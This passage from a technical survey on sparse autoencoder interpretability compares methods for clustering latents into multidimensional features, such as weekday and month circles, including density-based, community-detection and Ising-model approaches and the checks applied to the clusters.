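Every edge in this graph is also in the complete graph at the same threshold, so each cluster is either a cluster from the threshold method or a smaller piece of one. For example, suppose one plane holds six latents, at 0, 5, 10, 40, 45 and 50 degrees. With k = 2, each latent's two nearest neighbours are the other two in its own group of three, so no edge connects the groups. The vectors at 10 and 40 degrees are therefore in different clusters, even though their cosine is 0.87, far above τ. A circle could be split this way if an SAE tiles it unevenly, with several near-copies of some latents.

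A small k also doesn't prevent bridges. The seventh latent in the earlier example has the two vectors at 40 degrees as its nearest neighbours, so it still merges the planes.

The connectivity of nearest-neighbour graphs can be highly sensitive to noise, according to *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components, and Applications in Data Science* (2017). The paper proposes linking each point to k neighbours chosen at random from its K nearest, with K larger than k. This keeps the number of edges the same but makes the points within each true cluster much more likely to stay connected. Von Luxburg suggests a k of roughly log n for n points, which is about 11 for the Mistral SAE, but her aim is a connected graph for spectral clustering. Engels and colleagues treat each component of the graph as a cluster, so a connected graph would give them only one cluster. They need a graph that connects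 latents within each feature but not across features, and no rule of thumb guarantees that.

### Density-based clustering

The threshold method uses the same τ for the whole dictionary, although latents may be packed more tightly for some features than for others. HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, adapts to these differences and leaves latents that fit no cluster unassigned, as "noise".

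HDBSCAN first measures how isolated each latent is, for example by the distance to its second-nearest neighbour. It then replaces the distance between every two latents with their mutual reachability distance, which is the largest of their actual distance and their two isolation distances. *Fast instance-specific algorithm configuration with graph neural network* (2025), which applies HDBSCAN to a different problem, outlines the remaining stages. The algorithm builds a tree of nested clusters from these new distances, discards branches below a minimum size, and keeps the most stable clusters, meaning those that persist over a wide range of distance cutoffs.

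The adjustment weakens thin bridges, but it also penalizes sparse tiling. In the two-plane example, with distance defined as 1 minus the cosine, the vectors at 0 and 40 degrees are 0.23 apart. The second-nearest neighbour of the vector at 0 degrees is the one at 80 degrees, at a distance of 0.83, so the adjusted distance between 0 and 40 degrees rises to 0.83. The distance to the other plane is 1, so the adjustment removes most of the separation between the planes.

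Lim, Tantia and Sinem (2024) tried HDBSCAN on the SAEs of two small language models, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, and described the results in a forum post, *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*. They measured distance with cosine similarity and report a minimum cluster size of 3. In every layer of Gemma-2-2B, the algorithm labelled more than 90% of the latents as noise. In GPT-2 small, it assigned at most about 35% of a layer's latents to clusters, and it reached that share in only one layer.

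The remaining clusters were often easy to interpret. In one layer of GPT-2, a cluster of eight latents contained the days of the week and "yesterday", and a two-dimensional projection of it resembled the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found. Another cluster had 17 latents for compass directions, including several each for north, south, east and west.

A third cluster had 11 latents, whose automatic labels ranged from olive oil to punctuation and "specific numerical values". Grouping them showed that together they responded to recipes, which was not clear from their separate labels.

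A cluster can be easy to interpret without being a multidimensional feature. The compass cluster could be a circle of directions or a collection of near-synonyms with similar decoder vectors, and the post reports no irreducibility test that would distinguish the two. The large share of latents that HDBSCAN labels as noise may represent one-dimensional features, which should stay unclustered, or may tile multidimensional features too sparsely for HDBSCAN to group them.

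*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied SAEs trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize whole passages. It reordered the decoder matrix so that groups of related latents would appear as blocks, but found no meaningful blocks or clusters. Gao and colleagues had earlier found two blocks with the same method. This method works well for finding a few large divisions of the dictionary, but it could easily miss a weekday group of eight latents among thousands, so the result doesn't contradict the findings in GPT-2.

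### Are the clusters' subspaces nearly perpendicular?

Engels and colleagues also claim that the threshold method should produce clusters that span nearly perpendicular subspaces, because latents in different clusters have a cosine similarity below τ. Clustering would then produce the kind of subspaces that the multidimensional superposition hypothesis describes.

Their own appendix contains a bound that puts this to the test. Suppose that every two vectors in a collection have a cosine between −δ and δ, and divide the collection into groups of p vectors. Then for any unit vector in the span of one group and any unit vector in the span of another, the dot product is at most

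δp / (1 − δp)

in absolute value. For planes, p is 2. With δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.11, which is close to perpendicular. With δ = 0.25 it is already 1, which rules out nothing, because the dot product of two unit vectors never exceeds 1. With δ = 0.5, the threshold used for Mistral, the denominator is zero and there is no bound at all. A slightly tighter inequality from the same proof gives 2, which is equally empty.

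The bound also assumes that the vectors within each group are nearly perpendicular, but clustering puts similar vectors together. The span of two similar vectors includes the direction of the small difference between them, and that direction can coincide with one from another cluster.

Two clusters that the threshold method separates can still span a common direction. For example, cluster A could contain (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), and cluster B could contain (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 0.8 within each cluster and at most 0.36 between them, so the threshold method at τ = 0.5 separates them. But both spans contain the direction (0, 1, 0). If the similarity within each cluster is raised to 0.95, the highest cosine between clusters falls to 0.10, and the spans still share that direction.

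Negative cosines cause another problem. Nearly perpendicular vectors have a cosine close to zero, but the algorithm only requires the cosine to be below τ. If a plane contains latents at 0, 40, 180 and 220 degrees, a threshold of τ = 0.5 puts the first two in one cluster and the last two in another, even though both pairs span the same plane. Using the absolute value of the cosine would fix this case but not the previous one.

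The nearest-neighbour method guarantees even less, because it can separate latents whose cosine is above τ, as it did with the vectors at 10 and 40 degrees. Spectral clustering sets no limit on the cosine between latents in different clusters.

Most clusters for unrelated features are probably close to perpendicular, because two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral 7B typically have an absolute cosine of around 0.016. Researchers still have to measure this instead of assuming it. They can do so easily by taking an orthonormal basis for each span and computing the matrix of dot products between the two bases. The largest singular value of that matrix is the highest cosine between any direction in one span and any direction in the other.

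### Grouping by shared subspace

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) used k-subspace clustering, which looks directly for latents that share a subspace. The algorithm resembles k-means but replaces each centre with a low-dimensional subspace. It assigns every decoder vector to the closest subspace, refits each subspace to its vectors, and repeats. Levinson chose well-separated decoder vectors as starting points because this worked much better than a random start.

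K-subspace clustering can find groups that no cosine threshold can. Suppose each of two perpendicular planes has three latents, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Adding these three with positive strengths can produce any point in their plane, so they are enough to reconstruct a circle. The cosine between any two latents in the same plane is -0.5, while the cosine between latents in different planes is 0. Any threshold low enough to group the three latents in a plane would therefore also join the two planes. K-subspace clustering with two planes can separate them correctly, because no other division of the six vectors fits into two planes.

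After clustering the latents, the full procedure fits a geometric shape to each cluster. Levinson tested it on a small transformer trained on sequences from five independent hidden processes. The procedure recovered all five without supervision and explained 61% of the variance on average in new data. Levinson then clustered the 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The user has to choose the number of clusters, and Levinson ran the clustering once with 512 and once with 768.

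Even this approach needs more latents than dimensions. Any two vectors lie in a common plane, so if an SAE captures a circle with exactly two latents, their directions don't distinguish them from any other pair in the dictionary. More latents don't always help. If each of two perpendicular planes has latents pointing right, up, left and down, the eight vectors also fit perfectly into two wrong planes, one spanned by the two horizontal axes and the other by the two vertical axes.

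Bhalla and colleagues tested whether decoder direction identifies groups of latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They took three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), used labelled examples to select the top three latents for each, and computed the cosine similarities between all nine decoder vectors. They did not find high similarity within each set of three and low similarity between sets, which is the pattern expected if direction identified the groups.

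The test is small, and the way the latents were selected may have biased it against cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues may have picked the nine latents with the same one-at-a-time procedure they used in their reconstruction experiments. Such a procedure tends to choose dissimilar latents, because a latent with nearly the same direction as one already picked explains little more. If they did use it here, the result is weak evidence about whether chains of similar latents connect the rest of each manifold. The result still shows that some of a manifold's most important latents can point in quite different directions.

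## How are latents grouped by when they fire?

Latents that represent the same curved feature can point in quite different directions, so researchers also group latents by their firing patterns. This takes more work than comparing decoder vectors, because they have to run the language model and the SAE over a large amount of text and count how often each latent fires and how often each pair fires together. They use these counts to score each pair, then follow the same steps as for decoder vectors.

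Before counting how often latents fire together, researchers choose how strongly a latent must fire to count as on, and how large a window counts as "together". Some accept any strength above zero, and others set a higher threshold to keep out noise. The window can be a single token, a sentence or a whole passage. This choice matters a great deal for a feature like the day of the week. Latents for Monday and Tuesday rarely fire on the same token, but a timetable will set off both within a few lines, so they will seldom count as firing together unless the window is longer than a token.

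### Five scores for a pair of latents

Let p_i be the share of inputs on which latent i fires, p_j the share for latent j, and p_ij the share on which both fire. If the two had nothing to do with each other, p_ij would equal p_i × p_j. The common scores are:

- Conditional co-activation, p_ij / p_i, is the probability that j fires when i does. It changes if you swap the two latents.
- Jaccard similarity, p_ij / (p_i + p_j − p_ij), is the share of inputs with both latents on among the inputs with at least one on.
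- The phi coefficient, (p_ij − p_i p_j) / √(p_i(1 − p_i) p_j(1 − p_j)), is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. It runs from -1 to 1.
- Pointwise mutual information (PMI), log(p_ij / (p_i p_j)), compares the joint rate with the rate expected by chance. It is 0 at chance level.
- Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing the state of one latent reduces uncertainty about the other. It adds up p(a,b) log[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))] over the four combinations of on and off, and divides the total by √(H_i H_j), where H is the entropy (the uncertainty) of each latent alone. It runs from 0 to 1.

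These scores can disagree badly. The table applies them, with natural logarithms, to four made-up pairs of latents in a million tokens:

| Pair | Conditional | Jaccard | Phi | PMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fires 500,000 times, 250,000 together | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each fires 1,000 times, 500 together | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 6.2 | 0.37 |
| Each fires 10 times, once together | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 9.2 | 0.07 |
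| Each fires 1,000 times, never together | 0 | 0 | -0.001 | −∞ | 0.0001 |

The latents in the top row fire together exactly as often as chance predicts, and those in the next row fire together 500 times as often as that. Conditional co-activation and Jaccard each give the two pairs the same score because neither corrects for chance. PMI does, but it ranks the pair whose latents fire 10 times highest, based on a single token where both fire.

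The bottom row corresponds to two weekday latents that each fire only on their own day. Phi and NMI barely reflect this exclusion. PMI does, but it is also −∞ for any two rare latents that happen never to have fired together, and a large dictionary has many such pairs. None of the five scores is much use for finding a circle that has been split cleanly into latents that never fire together.

### Louvain and Leiden

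Spectral clustering works on these graphs too, but the user has to choose the number of clusters. Many researchers use community detection instead, which looks for groups with more edge weight inside them than their members' overall connectedness would predict. The usual measure of this is modularity:

Q = Σ [ W_c / M − γ (d_c / 2M)² ]

The sum runs over the communities. M is the total edge weight in the graph, W_c is the total weight of the edges inside community c, and d_c is the sum, over the nodes in c, of the weights of all edges at each node. The second term is the internal weight expected if the same nodes were linked at random. The resolution parameter γ is normally 1, and a higher value produces more, smaller communities.

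The Louvain algorithm raises Q greedily:

1. Put every latent in a community of its own.
2. Go through the latents, and move each one to the neighbouring community that raises Q most. Stop when no move helps.
3. Merge each community into a single node, and repeat from step 2 on the smaller graph.

Louvain can produce communities whose members aren't connected to each other. The Leiden algorithm, which *Return to basics* (2020) describes as a refined version of Louvain, guarantees connected communities by adding a stage that can split communities before each merge. The results of both algorithms depend on the order in which they visit the nodes, so they can differ between runs.

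Suppose a single edge joins two triangles of latents, and every edge has weight 1. Connected components would put all six latents in one cluster. With γ = 1, modularity is 0 for one community of six and 0.36 for the two triangles, so maximizing modularity keeps the triangles separate. If γ is below 0.29, the single community scores higher, and if γ is 3, breaking up the triangles gives the best score.

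Modularity is also known to miss small groups in large graphs. Merging two communities raises Q whenever the weight between them exceeds γ d_a d_b / 2M. This threshold falls as M grows, so in a large enough graph a single stray edge can merge two small, barely related groups.

### Clusters that correspond to topics

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) report the largest groupings in *The Geometry of Concepts*, first posted in 2024. They tested whether latents that fire together also lie near each other in activation space, like the functional lobes of a brain. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, through Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with about 16,000 latents. They counted a latent as firing if its strength exceeded 1, and two latents as co-occurring if both fired in the same 256-token block.

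Li and colleagues then ran spectral clustering on the co-occurrence scores, without using the decoder vectors. When they asked for two clusters, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and another mostly for long scientific papers.

They tried five scores: phi, Jaccard, the Dice and overlap coefficients, and simple matching. Dice is a rescaled Jaccard and ranks all pairs in the same order. The overlap coefficient divides the joint count by the count of the rarer latent, so it reaches 1 whenever the rarer latent fires only alongside the other. Simple matching is the share of inputs on which either both latents fire or neither does. Because it counts inputs where neither fires as agreement, it would give 0.998 to the pair in the table that never fires together.

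Phi matched the geometry best. The researchers compared the co-occurrence clusters with clusters based on cosine similarity, and also trained a classifier to predict a latent's cluster from its decoder vector. The first result was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled labels, and the second was 74 above the result with random vectors. These figures rule out a coincidence, but they don't measure how close the match is, because with 16,000 latents even a loose relationship would be many standard deviations above chance.

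So grouping latents by when they fire gives similar results to grouping them by decoder direction, at a coarse scale. This helps little in finding a weekday circle, because each of the three lobes holds thousands of latents.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, produced finer clusters for a practical purpose. They wanted to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset, which pairs a preferred answer to each prompt with a rejected one. Single latents were too narrow for this, because a large SAE splits one behaviour over many of them. The researchers trained an SAE with about 65,000 latents on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and clustered the latents as follows:

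1. Record whether each latent fires on each sample of the SAE's training text.
2. Compute the NMI of every pair.
3. Keep the top 1% of pairs as weighted edges.
4. Run Leiden, and drop communities with fewer than four latents.

This left 814 clusters, one of which covers texts about Judaism and Christianity. For each cluster, the researchers measured how much more often its latents fired on the preferred answers than on the rejected ones, and used this to predict how the model's own answers would change in training. The predictions fitted the changes well (R² = 0.9). The clusters are evidently useful summaries of topics and behaviours, but this result is not evidence for or against any of them being a single multidimensional feature.

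The settings are better suited to finding topics than circles. If the graph included all the latents, the top 1% of pairs would give about 21 million edges, and each latent would have 655 on average, so most of a weekday latent's edges would lead outside the weekday group. If Leiden maximised modularity with γ = 1 and the edges had roughly equal weights, one edge between two typical groups of eight latents would be enough to merge them. The 814 clusters average at most about 80 latents.

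Two other projects found groups of latents that match topics. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) applied the Louvain and Leiden community-detection algorithms to several similarity scores. One community of 11 latents corresponds to the programming language C++. Another, of 24, mixes the names "Allen" and "Adams", so a community need not have a single meaning. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve computed Jaccard scores on a biology textbook at four window sizes, from sentences to chapters. They first removed latents that weren't specific to biology, using history and geology textbooks for contrast, because latents for punctuation and formatting would otherwise have filled the graph. Latents from the same chapter then fell into the same region of the graph.

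### Combinations and ambiguous readings

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) came closer to multidimensional features, because they counted how often latents fired together on single tokens. They asked whether latents fire independently, as one would hope if each has its own meaning. In GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, many pairs fired together much less often than chance predicts, and some much more often.

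The researchers computed Jaccard similarities between latents based on when they fired, then searched for a similarity threshold at which the largest connected component had no more than 200 latents. In GPT-2, a latent counted as firing only when its activation exceeded 1.5. Most latents ended up alone. For the remaining clusters, they collected text on which the latents fired and plotted the principal components of the latents' activations.

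One cluster of eight latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 represents the days of the week. Seven fire on one day each, and the plot shows the days as a ring in the right order. The eighth is a hub that, in combination with the others, marks day names with no space in front of them. These names form a separate ring in the plot. Viewed alone, the hub looks like a second latent for Tuesday.

The seven latents for different days are in the same cluster only because each sometimes fires with the hub. They hardly ever fire on the same token as each other, so their Jaccard similarity to each other is close to zero. Clustering by co-firing can therefore find a circle that the SAE has split into separate latents if another latent fires with each of them. It can also miss some of these latents. The cluster for the months has the same structure but lacks May, although the SAE has a latent that seems to stand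 for May. A cluster in Gemma contains the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one", because the latent for "one" rarely fires with the others.

The order of the days has to come from the decoder vectors or from latents firing weakly on neighbouring days. If each day activates only its own latent, with equal strength, then all seven days are equally far apart in a space with one axis per latent, and Monday is no nearer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

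Clarke and colleagues sort many of their clusters into two kinds. In the first, latents combine like building blocks. For example, one Gemma cluster fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One of its latents fires in all of these expressions, while others stand for "some of" and "all of". The phrase tends to be something like "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger, and closer to "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. Because the latents' relative strengths reflect where the phrase falls between these extremes, the cluster is a plausible candidate for a continuous feature.

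In the second kind, the latents stand for competing readings of an ambiguous word. Five GPT-2 latents separate "how" in a question ("How did you guys meet?"), "how" for a degree ("how difficult this issue is") and "how" for a manner ("guidelines on how doctors can…"). Clear examples mainly activate the latents for one reading, while examples in between, such as "how I train you", activate several. A Gemma cluster for possessives similarly separates named people, generic people and objects.

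The researchers suggest that mixed firing may represent the model's uncertainty, but they didn't test this by changing the activations. The mixtures could also arise because a small SAE has no latent for the intermediate case. Clarke and colleagues raise this possibility for their building-block clusters. An SAE without a latent for "red circle" has to combine "red" with "circle", regardless of how the model represents it. Consistent with this, they found less co-firing and smaller clusters in larger SAEs.

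### How a shared topic imitates a link

None of these projects aimed to find curved features. Topics make such features harder to find by causing unrelated latents to fire together.

Suppose a topic, such as football, is present in 10% of inputs. Two latents, say one for team names and one for scores, each fire with probability 0.5 when the topic is present and 0.01 when it isn't. Within football inputs the two are independent, and within all other inputs they are independent as well. Each latent fires on

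0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059

of all inputs, so chance predicts that both fire on 0.059² = 0.0035 of them. The actual share is

0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0251

which is 7.2 times as much. The two latents have a conditional co-activation of 0.43, a Jaccard similarity of 0.27, a phi of 0.39, a PMI of 1.98 and an NMI of 0.17. All five scores point to a link, although neither latent has any effect on the other once you know the topic.

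Correcting for chance doesn't help here, because the chance rate is averaged over text on all topics, including football. The comparison has to hold the topic fixed. Nobody has a list of all the topics that matter, but many of an SAE's thousands of other latents respond to topics. As a workable substitute, we can test whether two latents still tend to fire together given the state of every other latent.

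For variables with a joint normal distribution, statisticians use the inverse of the covariance matrix, called the precision matrix. An entry is zero exactly when two variables are independent given all the others. The strengths of latents are far from normally distributed, since most are zero and none is negative. Bhalla and colleagues therefore reduce each latent to on or off and use the Ising model, which physicists invented to describe magnets and neuroscientists later applied to neurons that fire together.

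### The Ising model

Let s_i be +1 if latent i fires on an input and -1 if it doesn't. The model gives every on/off pattern s a probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

where the first sum runs over all pairs and the second over all latents. The field h_i sets how readily latent i fires on its own. The Ising coupling J_ij sets how far latents i and j favour or exclude each other. Of all the distributions that match the observed firing rates and pair rates, this one makes the fewest further assumptions (it has the highest entropy).

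The couplings are easier to read from the probability of one latent given all the others:

P(i fires | the rest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(h_i + Σ J_ij s_j)))

This is a logistic regression. Switching latent j from off to on multiplies the odds that latent i fires by exp(4J_ij), regardless of which other latents are on. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7, a coupling of -0.5 divides them by about 7, and a coupling of 0 doesn't change them. Without couplings, a latent that fires on one token in a thousand has a field of -3.45.

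In the football example, a model of the two latents alone gives them a coupling of 0.75, which multiplies the odds by 20. If we add a third latent that fires exactly when the topic is present, it has a coupling of 1.15 with each of the other two. The coupling between those two drops to zero, because the topic accounts for all of their co-firing.

Fitting J and h by ordinary maximum likelihood is infeasible because normalising the probabilities requires a sum over every possible pattern, and even 512 latents have about 10¹⁵⁴ patterns. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise the pseudo-likelihood, which replaces the probability of the whole pattern with the product of each latent's probability given the rest. This removes the sum over patterns and leaves one logistic regression per latent, with the constraint that J_ij equals J_ji.

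With 512 latents there are 130,816 couplings, and many would differ from zero by chance. Regularisation, a penalty on the couplings, pushes them towards zero. The researchers choose the strength of this penalty with the extended Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each nonzero coupling, more heavily when there are more candidates. With a million samples, 512 latents and the researchers' setting of 0.5 for the criterion, an extra coupling improves the criterion only if it raises a latent's log-likelihood by at least about 10.

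The fitted couplings become the edge weights of an affinity graph:

1. Take the absolute value of every coupling, so that strong exclusion counts as much as strong attraction.
2. Run Louvain on the resulting graph.
3. For each community, compute the principal components of its latents' strengths, and look for a sharp drop after the first few. Such a spectral gap means that the strengths vary in only a few dimensions.

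### Why exclusion becomes visible

Conditioning on the other latents makes exclusion easier to detect than the table of scores suggests, so using absolute values can be useful. Suppose that 1% of tokens are in a setting where a date is likely, and that each weekday latent fires on a tenth of those. Each then fires 1,000 times in a million tokens. If the latents for Monday and Thursday were independent given the setting, they would fire together about 100 times. They never do, and a coupling that accounts for this raises the log-likelihood by roughly 100, provided that some other latent marks the setting.

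The Monday latent never fires together with an equally common latent for "giraffe" either. Giraffes and dates have no setting in common, so chance predicts only about 1 coincidence, and a coupling between the two latents barely improves the fit. The regularisation therefore removes that coupling but keeps the one between Monday and Thursday.

This separation depends on the amount of text. With 100 million tokens, the expected number of coincidences with "giraffe" rises to 100 as well, and the coupling would remain. Enough data would link every latent that stands for a single word to every other such latent.

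### Coupling signs in the three regimes

Bhalla and colleagues expect the couplings within a manifold's group to be positive under capture, strongly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. They average the signs of a group's couplings to get its signed cohesion, which ranges from -1 to 1. A small group with a value near 1 indicates capture, a large group near -1 indicates shattering, and a large group in the middle indicates dilution.

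For example, suppose each of seven weekday latents also fires a little on the neighbouring days. The 7 neighbouring pairs have positive couplings and the other 14 have negative ones, so the signed cohesion is (7 − 14)/21 = −0.33. That would count as dilution if the cutoff were 0.5.

The measure can be misleading because regularisation sets many couplings to exactly zero, which pulls the average towards zero. A group with 60 negative couplings and 130 zeros scores -0.32, and so looks diluted even though none of its couplings are positive. Judging whether a group is "small" also requires knowing the dimension of the manifold, which is unknown for a newly discovered one.

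The expected signature of capture is based on the assumption that two latents can cover a circle. Michaud and colleagues expect an arrangement of four latents when intensity varies. The latents in the four neighbouring pairs would then attract each other and those in the two opposite pairs would exclude each other, giving a signed cohesion of 0.33. This solution would look much like dilution, even though it uses only four latents.

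The spectral-gap check has a similar problem with shattering. If seven latents fire one at a time, equally often and equally strongly, their activations vary by the same amount in six directions. The variance doesn't drop after the second direction, so the check would reject a perfectly shattered circle. Running it on the restricted reconstruction would avoid this, because the decoder vectors put the seven points back into a plane.

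### Recovery of the synthetic manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on their synthetic benchmark, where each sample is the sum of points from 4 of 48 known manifolds. When the latents are ordered by true manifold, a successful fit should give a coupling matrix with blocks along the diagonal. The blocks were clean with roughly 8 to 16 active latents. They were weak with fewer, because single latents represented several manifolds, and they fragmented with more, under dilution. Decoding through the recovered groups reproduced the shapes of all eight types of manifold.

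The evidence is a set of pictures, with no score for how many latents were grouped correctly. It is most convincing around the active counts at which the SAEs came closest to capture. The theory also predicts clear communities under shattering, but the SAEs with the lowest active counts didn't shatter neatly enough to test this. Bhalla and colleagues place real SAEs in the dilution regime, where they expect communities to be poorly defined, and they call grouping after training a workaround.

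The benchmark also leaves out the problem that the Ising model is supposed to solve, because it has no topics. The researchers drew the four manifolds for each sample at random, so any two manifolds occur together 23% less often than chance, because there are only four places to fill. With no shared cause to remove, phi might have recovered the groups as well as the Ising model did. Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with simpler scores only on Llama.

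### Does a zero coupling mean independence?

The case for the Ising model relies on the classical theorem that J_ij is zero exactly when latents i and j are independent given all the others. The theorem assumes that the pairwise model is correct and that every on/off pattern has nonzero probability.

TopK SAEs violate the second assumption because exactly k latents fire on every input, which makes patterns with any other number of active latents impossible. If you know the state of every latent but one, you can work out the last by counting. It is on if k − 1 of the others are on, and off if k are. No latent is independent of another in this sense.

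This also affects the fit. If every coupling has the same negative value and the fields match, the model predicts each latent from the number of others that are active, and its predictions keep improving as the couplings get stronger. Without regularisation, the best fit to any TopK SAE would be a uniform, infinitely strong repulsion that carries no information about features.

How much this matters depends on how many latents are active at once. If exactly 3 of an SAE's 512 latents fired on each input, chosen at random, any two would fire together a third less often than if they fired independently. With 8 active latents the shortfall is 12%, and with 64 out of 32,768 it is under 2%. For the search on Llama, Bhalla and colleagues removed most of the problem by using a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. Latents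 that never fire together still violate the assumption in any SAE, and only regularisation keeps their couplings finite.

Recording only whether a latent is on or off also discards how strongly it fires. In the "some of" and "all of" cluster, "many of" and "almost all of" can activate the same latents and differ only in which fires more strongly, so the Ising model would treat them as the same pattern. It could still group those latents, and a researcher could then use their strengths to examine the cluster's shape. The loss is more serious for latents that fire weakly on many inputs, because Bhalla and colleagues count any activation above zero as on, which gives a weak activation the same weight as a strong one. Li and colleagues and Clarke and colleagues used higher thresholds.

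Conditioning on the other latents removes the coupling from a shared cause only if those latents indicate whether the cause is present. In the football example, the coupling fell from 0.75 to zero because a third latent tracked the topic perfectly. If only the original two latents responded to the topic, the coupling would stay at 0.75. Several imperfect latents can replace a perfect one. Suppose ten others respond to football in the same way as the first two. When three of the ten fire, the odds are more than 100 to 1 that the topic is present, and when only one fires, they are about 84 to 1 against.

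But the pairwise model can't use those ten as a single signal, and would tend to spread the topic's influence over weak positive couplings among all twelve. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect for normally distributed variables. Direct links produce a sparse part of the precision matrix, and hidden causes add a low-rank part, a broad pattern that a few vectors can describe. Methods for normal variables can estimate the two parts separately. The Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues fit has no separate term for hidden causes, so the graph given to Louvain contains both kinds of coupling, and a community may still reflect a topic.

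## What have the searches found, and how were the clusters checked?

A clustering algorithm returns only lists of latents. To see whether the latents in a cluster trace out a circle, share a topic or have nothing in common, researchers turn the cluster into a cloud of points and look at its shape.

### From a cluster to a cloud of points

Engels and colleagues get this cloud from the restricted reconstruction, which keeps only the contributions of the cluster's latents and skips activations on which none of them fires. Skipping these is essential because weekday latents are off on nearly all text, so almost every point would otherwise be at the origin. The researchers then plot the cloud's principal components two at a time, with points coloured by token.

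The circles usually appear in the second and third components. The first component measures intensity, and the ring widens as intensity grows, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone, which takes up three dimensions rather than the circle's two. The real shapes may be even more complicated. In the autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on word occurrences, the months also undulate along a third component.

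The alternative is to project the original activations onto the span of the cluster's decoder vectors, ignoring how strongly the latents fire. The two methods differ most when the cluster is incomplete. Suppose an SAE represents a circle with four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, and the clustering finds only "right" and "up". The restricted reconstruction gets the upper right quarter of the circle correct. A point at 120 degrees has true coordinates (-0.5, 0.87), but only "up" fires in the cluster, so the reconstruction puts it at (0, 0.87). The upper left quarter therefore collapses onto a vertical line, and the lower right quarter collapses onto a horizontal one. Neither latent fires in the lower left quarter, so that quarter is lost. Projection recovers the full circle because the two decoder vectors span the plane.

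Bhalla and colleagues compared the methods on the days and colours manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, using three latents for each manifold, selected with labelled examples. They plotted the projection, the restricted reconstruction and the raw strengths of the three latents next to the principal components of the original activations. They judged by eye that the projection matched the continuous shape best.

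Their set-up favoured projection in two ways. First, it used only three latents, far fewer than the SAE uses for these manifolds, and restricted reconstruction loses the most when so few are used. Second, it used template sentences in which little besides the day or the colour changes. A projection keeps everything the activation contains along the chosen directions, including traces of unrelated features. These traces barely vary across the templates, but they vary more in ordinary text. They grow with the number of latents. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions keeps about 2% of its length in a given plane, which is harmless, but about 16% in the span of 100 latents. Projection also produces a point for every token, so someone has to choose which tokens to plot, whereas restricted reconstruction selects them automatically.

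The methods can also be used together. In their causal test, described below, Engels and colleagues found a plane with the restricted reconstruction and then projected ordinary activations onto it.

### Scoring the clouds

Nobody wants to inspect thousands of plots, so Engels and colleagues turned their definition of irreducibility into two numbers for a two-dimensional cloud.

The separability index measures whether the cloud splits into two independent coordinates. The program rotates the plane through 1,000 angles, estimates the mutual information between the two coordinates at each, and keeps the smallest value. A value near zero means that the two coordinates are nearly independent at some angle.

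The mixture index measures whether the points concentrate near a line, as they would if one of two features were often off. The program searches for the straight band that contains the largest share of the points. The band's half-width is a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from its centre line. A high share suggests a mixture of lower-dimensional features.

For each cluster they averaged both indices over up to four planes (components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5), and ranked the clusters by

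separability × (1 − mixture)

The mixture index barely distinguishes a continuous circle from seven separate clumps. For points spread evenly around a perfect circle, the best band runs along the edge and contains 22% of them. For seven tight, evenly spaced clumps, the best band passes through two clumps and contains 29% of the points. Neither index uses the tokens' meanings, so a ring that ran Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Sunday would score exactly as well as one in calendar order.

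A person has to identify the order by looking at the plot. A correct order is strong evidence that the arrangement isn't an accident, because seven items can go around a ring in 360 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and twelve items in about 20 million. But it doesn't show that the network treats the ring as a unit, since separate features that tend to occur together can also form a ring.

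### The first searches, in GPT-2 and Mistral

Engels and colleagues looked at about 500 of the 1,000 clusters that spectral clustering produced from a layer-7 SAE for GPT-2 small. In the three that stood out, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century were each arranged in order around a circle.

They had picked out these clusters by eye, and then checked how the score ranked them among all 1,000. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. If the score were unrelated to such shapes, the chance of all three ranking in the top 28 would be about 1 in 50,000. But the exact ranks depend on how the two indices are combined. Another scheme ranked the clusters on each index separately and used the better of each cluster's two ranks. Under that scheme, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

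Other clusters scored higher, but their meaning is mostly unclear. All the top clusters show clear patterns when coloured by the current token. Two of them, built around "such" and "B", also show some grouping by the next token. Engels and colleagues mention that this might reflect the model's beliefs about what follows, but they don't pursue the idea.

In the Mistral 7B search, at layer 8, the nearest-neighbour method gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents, of which about 2,000 were inspected. Days and months appeared again, but nothing else was both interesting and clearly irreducible. The Mistral circles have some extra detail, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and the seasons among the months, such as "winter" between December and January.

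That makes three clear finds in about 500 clusters and two in about 2,000. Engels and colleagues say they don't know why there weren't more, and give four possible reasons:

- They may have failed to recognise some of the high-scoring features.
- Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions.
- The clustering may be too weak to find some of them.
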